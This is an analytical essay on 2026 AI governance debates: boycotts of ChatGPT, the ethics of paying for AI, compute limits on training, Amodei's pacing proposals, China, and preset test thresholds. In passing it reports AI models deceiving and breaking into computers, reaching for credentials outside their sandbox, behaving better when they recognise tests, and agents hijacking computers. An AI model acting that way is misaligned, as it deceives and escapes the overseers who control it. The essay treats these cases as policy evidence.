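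OpenAI's revenue has kept growing, and third-quarter sales were nearly three times as high as a year earlier (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion*, 2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes this as a rebound from a period of slower growth. The boycott might have contributed to the slower growth, but so might competition, and no public data separates their effects.

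### Switching is easier than quitting

Many of the people who left ChatGPT probably went to Claude. Claude's use in the United States rose by 51% on 28 February, and on 2 March it became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, 11 of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main chatbot came from ChatGPT. The sample is tiny, and people who switch to any chatbot are likely to come from the market leader. Respondents also routinely used two or three chatbots, so leaving one is easy.

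The historian Rutger Bregman, an early promoter of QuitGPT, argues in The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT* that the great boycotts worked because anyone could buy a different coffee or choose a different beer. Easy switching plausibly helps if the aim is to punish one company, but people who move from ChatGPT to Claude are still paying for frontier AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help. People who fear that process don't slow it by moving their subscriptions to Anthropic.

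Punishing one company can still change how companies behave. Sam Altman responded to the protests by saying publicly that OpenAI's agreements do not permit domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon had given OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. Losing a million subscriptions would cost the company $240 million a year, so a boycott could plausibly make a contract like that unprofitable. A boycott would also reward any company that had turned the contract down. Alberto welcomes the campaign partly because it makes the industry more competitive, but closer competition could worsen a race to build stronger models.

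A boycott of all generative AI would avoid this problem. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) called for one in September. Marcus doesn't expect extinction, but he fears catastrophes such as engineered diseases and attacks on vital infrastructure, and he has lost faith that the American government will act. He considers a boycott a last resort and would end it once the companies can make AI that people can trust. Until then, he wants them to stop building, or at least deploying, systems they can't control. He answers the objection that China would continue by saying that it's time to make a deal with China.

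A general boycott would require much more than QuitGPT does. Users would have to go without language models, and the companies would have to give up their main business plan, which is worth vastly more to them than one military contract. The companies would have no financial reason to agree unless the boycott threatened to cost them even more. The boycott could succeed only if it were far larger than any so far, or if it persuaded politicians to step in.

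Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, shares many of the critics' fears about AI but thinks nobody can "boycott it out of existence". The essay treats this as a collective action problem. A programmer who refuses AI bears the consequences alone, perhaps a missed promotion, while any reduction in risk is shared among eight billion people. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the refusing to others, even if all of them would prefer that everyone refused. A law solves this problem by binding everyone at once.

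A movement might not need everyone to join if enough people can change what others consider normal. Alberto cites a 2018 experiment in which Damon Centola and colleagues planted people in small groups to push for a new convention. The groups adopted it when these people made up 25% of the members, but smaller minorities failed. A quarter of ChatGPT's users would have been 225 million people. Alberto concedes that the threshold may be lower for a product that people can easily replace.

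### Is it wrong to pay?

Some people refuse to use language models because they don't want to take part in something harmful, even if refusing changes nothing. In his March post *Against Vibes Part 2* (Bowman, 2026), William Bowman tries to work out what this principle requires. He thinks people must not cause harm they can reasonably foresee, whatever the benefits.

Bowman rejects most of the usual arguments for refusing to use LLMs. For example, he argues that electricity can come from clean sources, and he blames careless AI-written papers on the people who submit them. But he does accept the argument that the AI industry takes power from workers and uses it to do harm, so it is wrong to strengthen the industry. For him, that includes spreading its claims uncritically and helping it push its products into new places.

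Bowman doesn't think an ordinary subscription strengthens the industry. He argues that money from investors and lenders keeps the companies going, that their revenue is small by comparison, and that most subscriptions seem to lose them money. He writes that the industry would have as much power as it has now even if everyone on Earth boycotted it. We can check this against company accounts published since then. The table combines figures from Nolan, Landymore and The Information with those in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

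| Company and quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first | $4.7 billion | About $6.4 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, second | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | 109% |
| Anthropic, third | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% |
| OpenAI, third | About $10 billion | About $21 billion | 48% |

Bowman's premise is wrong about Anthropic, whose customers now pay for nearly everything it does and were already paying for about three-quarters of it when he wrote. By the middle of 2026, the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still held almost $132 billion. The premise is closer to the truth for OpenAI, although its customers also cover about half of its costs, an estimate based on an adjusted loss that may leave out some expenses. Some heavy users surely cost more than they pay, but the average customer does not,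 since Anthropic's computing costs were only 48% of its revenue in the second quarter.

He is right that a boycott would take a long time to hurt. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line. At its current rate of spending, that would last about two years even if every customer left, though new investors would then be very hard to find. If dangerous AI is less than two years away, even a total boycott might be too slow to stop it.

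Bowman counts even a very small contribution to harm as unethical, so if customers do fund the industry, his principle implies that buying a subscription is wrong. He almost follows this in practice, having spent only $10 on the technology. In a note added after publication, he accepts that usage figures may help companies attract investment, and calls this "a pretty compelling argument". He still uses some professional models that are free to him as a university teacher, and thinks this costs the industry a little money. However, if his university pays for that access, his use may help persuade it to renew the contract.

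Bowman's principle allows some uses, because he thinks that neither choice is unethical when acting and failing to act both cause harm. This exception would cover a clinician in Nairobi who believes that an LLM will help her avoid a serious mistake, even if her clinic's payments strengthen OpenAI, but not someone who wants help with a birthday poem.

Other professions have argued about complicity for longer. In 2020 the American Institute of Architects banned its members from designing spaces for executions or prolonged solitary confinement, after a campaign that began in 2003. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) recounts the main objection, that architects who cared less about human rights would design those spaces instead. The campaigners replied that a kinder design would still help sustain an unjust system.

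An engineer who trains frontier models is in a similar position to the architect. A customer's part is much smaller and more remote, closer to that of a taxpayer whose money helps build the prison, except that the customer can stop paying. So it is reasonable to refuse on principle, but hard to condemn people who don't. Such a personal principle also gives little support to a legal ban on use, because a ban would bind people who don't share it.

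Refusal can also lead to more effective action. Prospect describes how Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at MIT, was working with a team on software to predict how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. Community organisers persuaded her that this work would support an unjust system, and the team instead modelled the risk that a judge would unlawfully keep someone in jail. People who cancel an AI subscription could likewise give the money to campaigns for legal limits on training. If a million of them gave their $240 a year, they would raise $240 million, almost twice the $125 million that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, said it raised in 2025. Those donations would probably slow development more than a 0.35% cut in Anthropic's revenue.

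## Should limits fall on use or on development?

A company can withhold a model from all customers and still run it internally, as OpenAI did with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A pause in training stops the next model but doesn't restrict the ones a billion people already use.

The better target for limits depends on where the harm starts. Rules about products and customers can address harms that require access to a model, such as a chatbot feeding a teenager's despair or a criminal using a model to hack. But if people lose control of an AI system, that may well happen inside the company that built it, before anyone has bought it. Withholding a model from sale may not slow its developer much either. Although the company would lose revenue, it could use the chips that would have served customers for research.

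### Why limits are harder after training

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026), who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, asks whether governments could still restrain advanced AI if they decided to do so later. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Suppose training takes 100,000 chips and running the model takes eight. To prevent training, a government can watch a small number of enormous data centres, but to prevent people from running the finished model, it would have to find clusters 12,500 times smaller.

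Ordering the developer to delete the model wouldn't solve this. The parameters of the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips. Even an honest developer couldn't prove it had deleted every copy.

Barnett describes an international agreement that would ban training models with more than a set amount of computation. Governments would move large clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and would track new chips from the factory onward. People could keep using existing models.

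The main weakness of limiting the computing power used in training is that developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If that continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take one chip in about ten years at the slow rate, and in less than three at the fast rate. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and Barnett thinks they would also have to restrict some AI research for the restraint to last more than a few months. Inspectors might have to interview researchers regularly about their work, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

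Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away the option of restraint and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. By contrast, states that refuse inspections can change their minds later. The risk of developments that are so hard to reverse is a good argument for starting to track chips now, which costs little and doesn't commit anyone to a pause. It is a weaker argument for an immediate ban, because nobody knows how close those five developments are.

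### When models build their successors

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor, even if the model itself is harmless. Amodei also gave recursive self-improvement as one of two reasons for slowing down in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. His other reason was the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

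There is some evidence of the speed-up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The typical Anthropic engineer was already producing eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' website. The amount of code again seems to have grown much more than the pace of improvement.

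Suppose a new generation of models takes a year to build without AI, and each generation doubles the speed of research. The next generation takes six months, the one after that takes three, and all later generations together fit into the remaining three months of that year. If each generation makes research only 20% faster, the next ten take just over four years. Regulators would have time to react at this slower pace, but the faster one could be too quick for any regulator to keep up with. The limited supply of chips and the time that experiments take make the faster case less likely, but nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

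All of this happens inside the companies, so an age limit or a ban on AI therapy would do nothing about it.

### Would a ban on superintelligence cover today's models?

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from Sanders and Casar, is the strictest American proposal. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that tried to violate or evade the law would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution, and a person could get up to 20 years in prison.

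The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" over a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Under the first definition, the law could plausibly cover models already on sale. A model need only match human performance on a broad range of tasks, and the definition doesn't specify which humans. The Future of Life Institute's statement, by contrast, is about AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all tasks. Today's best models write, translate, program and answer medical questions at least as well as most adults. A company could reply that its models still fail at tasks people find easy, or that "human performance" means that of the best experts. But the clause on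 easy modification would make that defense harder, because someone could add tools to a model or retrain it.

If a court accepted the broad reading, the ban on development would also ban use. Companies would have to withdraw the models, and the new agency would supervise their destruction. Sanders and Casar presumably don't intend this, since in their summary they treat the pause and the ban as separate measures and expect the agency to permit safe AI. But they mention no exemption for existing products, and a company that risked dissolution would not want to rely on their intentions.

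The second definition is narrower, because no model on sale is known to be capable of disempowering humanity. However, a regulator might recognise such a system only after someone had built it, which is too late if Barnett is right. One solution would be for the law to require permission for any training run above a certain size, and to use a stricter definition to decide which finished models people must stop using. Existing models could stay in use unless tests showed a specific danger.

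Sanders has also proposed a moratorium on new data centres, in a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. This would limit both use and development, because both need chips and electricity. It would help towns that are short of power or water, but it is an untargeted way to prevent catastrophe, because companies could still train stronger models in their existing data centres, perhaps by leaving less computing power for customers.

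### Amodei's two plans

Amodei's September plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices and how it trains its models. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

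The November sequel is closer to a draft law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
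3. Every frontier company has to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model has to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone uses it to improve future frontier models.
5. The government controls the pace of frontier development.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that, for the fifth, he considers capping the computing that companies may use for AI research, but prefers to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

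| | Sanders–Casar bill | Amodei, September | Amodei, November | Barnett's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training stronger models | Stops until the new agency has rules | Continues at an agreed pace | Needs a risk assessment, and the government can block it | Stops above a set amount of computing |
| Use inside the company | The agency monitors it | Evaluators monitor it | Evaluators monitor it, and new models wait before helping to build others | Continues for existing models |
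| Public release | The agency reviews models first | Companies follow common standards | Testers check models, and the government can block them | Continues for existing models |
| Other countries | The United States seeks agreements and uses export controls | Democracies try to coordinate with China | The United States keeps export controls while it seeks coordination | Countries inspect one another |

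Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the benefits of AI, doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, and thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. Supporters of the bill are unlikely to accept that last claim. The disagreement matters because his outline lets a company that passes every check build superintelligence, which the bill doesn't allow.

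### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic has taken several steps of its own, which news reports sometimes confused. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks, from November to January. It wanted more time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. CyberScoop's article instead attributes the six weeks to a pause in releasing the company's latest model.

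Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. Amodei doesn't name the models or give an end date. The company also held back full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. When a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models.

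In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates how much time such measures gain. These estimates are medians from a model with very uncertain results.

| Measure | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
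| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues in the meantime, so the postponed training run can presumably start with better methods.

A waiting period also delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, 90 days of work with the old model would take 75 days with the new one, so researchers lose 15 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose 45. The wait therefore slows ordinary progress only a little and runaway progress much more. It also limits how often one model can help to build a better one, to at most six times a year with a 60-day wait and 26 times with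 a 14-day wait.

The rule would still be easy to weaken. A company could make many small improvements and argue that none produced a significantly more capable model. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's own version also lets staff use the new model immediately for safety and security work. Such work can also advance capabilities, since a method that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable. Embedded evaluators could check for both problems, which is a good reason to introduce them first.

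### What would people do with more time?

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to use them to study the dangers that matter now. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive and break into computers, so researchers can find out what makes them do it and test remedies.

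Researchers' need for access to strong models also favours limits on training over limits on use. A broad ban on use might take that access away. During a pause in training, they could study the existing models without having to keep up with new ones.

But time is useful only if enough people work on the problem. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others. A hundred people do about 12 years of work in six weeks, and 100 years of work in a year. So if they stay in their new jobs, the move will probably contribute far more than the delay. Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which is useful even if nobody solves alignment.

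Lifland thinks the risk can become very small only after many years of slower progress. If he is right, an extra year helps mainly when governments use it to prepare for a longer slowdown. They could start tracking chips, test ways for rival countries to verify that each is observing a pause, and train inspectors, none of which requires a stronger model. Amodei expects much more from a year or two of research, but he offers no measure of progress for judging whether that time was enough.

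### China and open-weight models

The usual argument against slowing down is that rivals would not. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is nine months and only American companies stop for a year, Chinese developers who keep their pace will be three months ahead by the end of it. The world would then face much the same risk, and less careful developers might be in the lead.

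The calculation probably overstates how quickly China would catch up. The Decoder reported on an analysis, cited by Anthropic, in which Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, has only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies make up part of the difference with smuggled chips and foreign data centres. Anthropic has also accused some of them of training on its models' answers, and they would have less to copy if American progress paused. Better enforcement of export controls could therefore make a short American slowdown safer. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) names three chip bills that Amodei supports for this reason.

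A long slowdown would still need China's agreement, which is awkward to seek while trying to keep China behind. The Internet Governance Project (2026) points out this conflict in its comments on the letter from 1,134 AI employees. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in developing AI, and a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to stop is meant to preserve America's lead. An article for the Toda Peace Institute therefore proposes starting a process at the United Nations, with a body whose authority extends beyond any one coalition.

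Rivals have agreed to inspections before. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Chips are easier to hide than missile silos, but the largest data centres are not, because they use as much electricity as a city. China and the United States have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This first step is far from a treaty, but it shows that the two governments can cooperate on some aspects of AI safety.

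Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. This seems better than assuming China will refuse, though much would depend on whether American intelligence could tell how fast Chinese developers were moving.

Open-weight models weaken limits on use more than limits on training. Users can replace a withdrawn model with a Chinese download within minutes, whereas Chinese developers would need months and many chips to catch up after a limit on American training. But if anyone published the parameters of a catastrophically dangerous model, both kinds of limit would largely fail, because the model would run on clusters too small to monitor. An agreement on training would therefore also have to cover publishing parameters.

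### Who would write and enforce the rules?

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, accepts that Amodei is sincere. But he argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that all of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic, which already follows many of the practices it wants to impose on others. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock-market listing.

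Karpf's best objection is that evaluators invited by Anthropic lack the power of bank supervisors, who are there by law and backed by regulators that can impose huge fines. An invited evaluator depends on Anthropic's goodwill, sits beside people who may earn five times as much, and will probably apply for a job there. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

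The November outline addresses part of this. Evaluators would be compulsory, the government could block training, and states could pass stricter laws. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules, which is an odd request if he aims to protect his own company. The pay problem remains, but solving it would be cheap. Fifty evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, or 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue. The government could collect the money from the companies, pay the evaluators itself, and bar them for several years from joining any company they had inspected.

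A regulator can also abuse its power. The June withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 showed how quickly officials can act without published rules. Power over internal training would be easier to misuse, because the public wouldn't notice if a model never appeared. The government might also exempt its own military, which could want the most dangerous models more than anyone else. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland doubts that officials can avoid disputed judgements while nobody can measure risk well, but thinks leaving the decision to them is still better than leaving it to companies. Court appeals and promptly published reasons would reduce the risk of abuse but not remove it.

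David Sacks's dare to the four AI chiefs to slow down voluntarily implies that they don't need a law if they believe what they write. Anthropic's delays support him to some extent, since the company acted alone and its shares rose about 7% when trading opened that day. That suggests investors didn't expect six weeks of delay to do much damage.

But Anthropic chose a 14-day wait for itself and recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone, as one would expect if acting alone puts a company at a disadvantage. In June it had supported a pause only if several leading labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Sacks is right that each company is free to slow down alone, but companies may break competition law if they agree among themselves to do so. Amodei therefore says that some forms of coordination need government support.

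Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a voluntary delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would use the six weeks for later stages of training, which an evaluator inside the company could find out in a day.

### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose most limits on who may build or have AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. A better model doesn't immediately change a hospital, because someone has to turn it into a product, test it and persuade people to change how they work. They conclude that society has time to notice problems and adapt.

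Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions aimed at superintelligence would worsen dangers that are more likely. If only a few companies may have strong models, those companies gain enormous power, and everyone relies on the same few systems. The protection also fails as soon as one copy leaks. They prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage whoever causes it. Hospitals can fix software flaws and keep paper records for emergencies, laboratories can screen orders for dangerous DNA, and companies can restrict which systems an AI agent may touch. These measures take little away from ordinary users, and they also protect against human criminals and the misuse of open-weight models.

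The evidence on adoption largely supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Programmers with AI tools wrote far more code than they turned into finished software, and clinicians in Nairobi ignored most of the good warnings they got. The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to them. They predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. By 2026, AI was raising far more in donations than professional canvassers, which comes uncomfortably close to contradicting that prediction.

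Slow adoption elsewhere is also a poor guide to what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic doesn't need approval from an outside institution, such as a hospital board, before its own researchers start using a new model, and it already has the chips and staff. If recursive self-improvement is possible, it will face fewer of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe than other uses of AI.

In a guide published in September 2025, they clarified that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant or predictable. Two months later they wrote a joint statement with Lifland and other members of the AI Futures Project, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, that transparency and audits are useful, and that very strong general AI wouldn't be a normal technology if it were deployed soon. They also agreed that governments should watch for a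 secret, rapid cycle of self-improvement. These positions overlap a good deal with Amodei's first three principles, but not with proposals for a ban.

Resilience and a slowdown can also support each other. A hospital that needs two years to replace old software is safer if the next big improvement in hacking takes two years to arrive. But resilience isn't enough for anyone who takes seriously Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a superintelligence would overcome every defense people prepare.

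### Rules set in advance

People who disagree about the danger may still agree on what would change their minds. A rule set in advance specifies a test, a result that triggers a limit, and the limit itself. Someone who thinks models will never produce that result would expect to lose nothing by agreeing to the rule.

Anthropic tests how often a model uses passwords or files from outside its sandbox. A law forbidding general internal use of any model that did so in more than 5% of scenarios would have blocked Mythos 5 (39%) and allowed Mythos 5.2 (3.1%). It would also have given the company a strong reason to improve the model, which is why Amodei prefers such limits to a cap on computing.

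Without such a rule, people tend to decide what a warning means after it arrives. Several of Baum's warning signs appeared in 2026, but nobody had promised to respond in any particular way. Similarly, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said this autumn it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The 14-day wait came weeks later, and Amodei calls it an experiment that may grow longer. A company can also withdraw its own promises. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, but in February 2026 it dropped the promise to stop even if its competitors continued.

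Tests have serious weaknesses, though. Models increasingly show signs of recognizing tests, and may behave better when they do. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If a model completes 1,000 runs without a dangerous action, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 clean runs, and even that rate could mean many failures if a company runs millions of agents. Developers could also train a model to pass a particular test without making it safer in general, so regulators would have to keep some tests secret and change them often.

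These problems explain why Lifland prefers a cap on the computing that companies use for AI research. Officials can measure computing before anything dangerous exists, and a model's behavior can't distort the count of chips used. But a cap treats careful and careless companies alike. A law could set a default cap and raise it for companies that pass the tests and let evaluators confirm the results.

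The test also has to come before training ends if the danger is that a finished model can't be reliably deleted. Regulators could test smaller models built with the same methods, then test the large one at intervals during training and stop the run at the first failure. They would need a wide safety margin, because abilities can appear suddenly and nobody can yet predict them reliably from a smaller model.

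A rule of this kind also needs to state how a pause ends. If a model fails, its developer should know which result would let training resume, who will check it and how soon. Otherwise the developer has little reason to spend money on making the model safer, and a pause that nearly everyone wanted to be temporary could last indefinitely.
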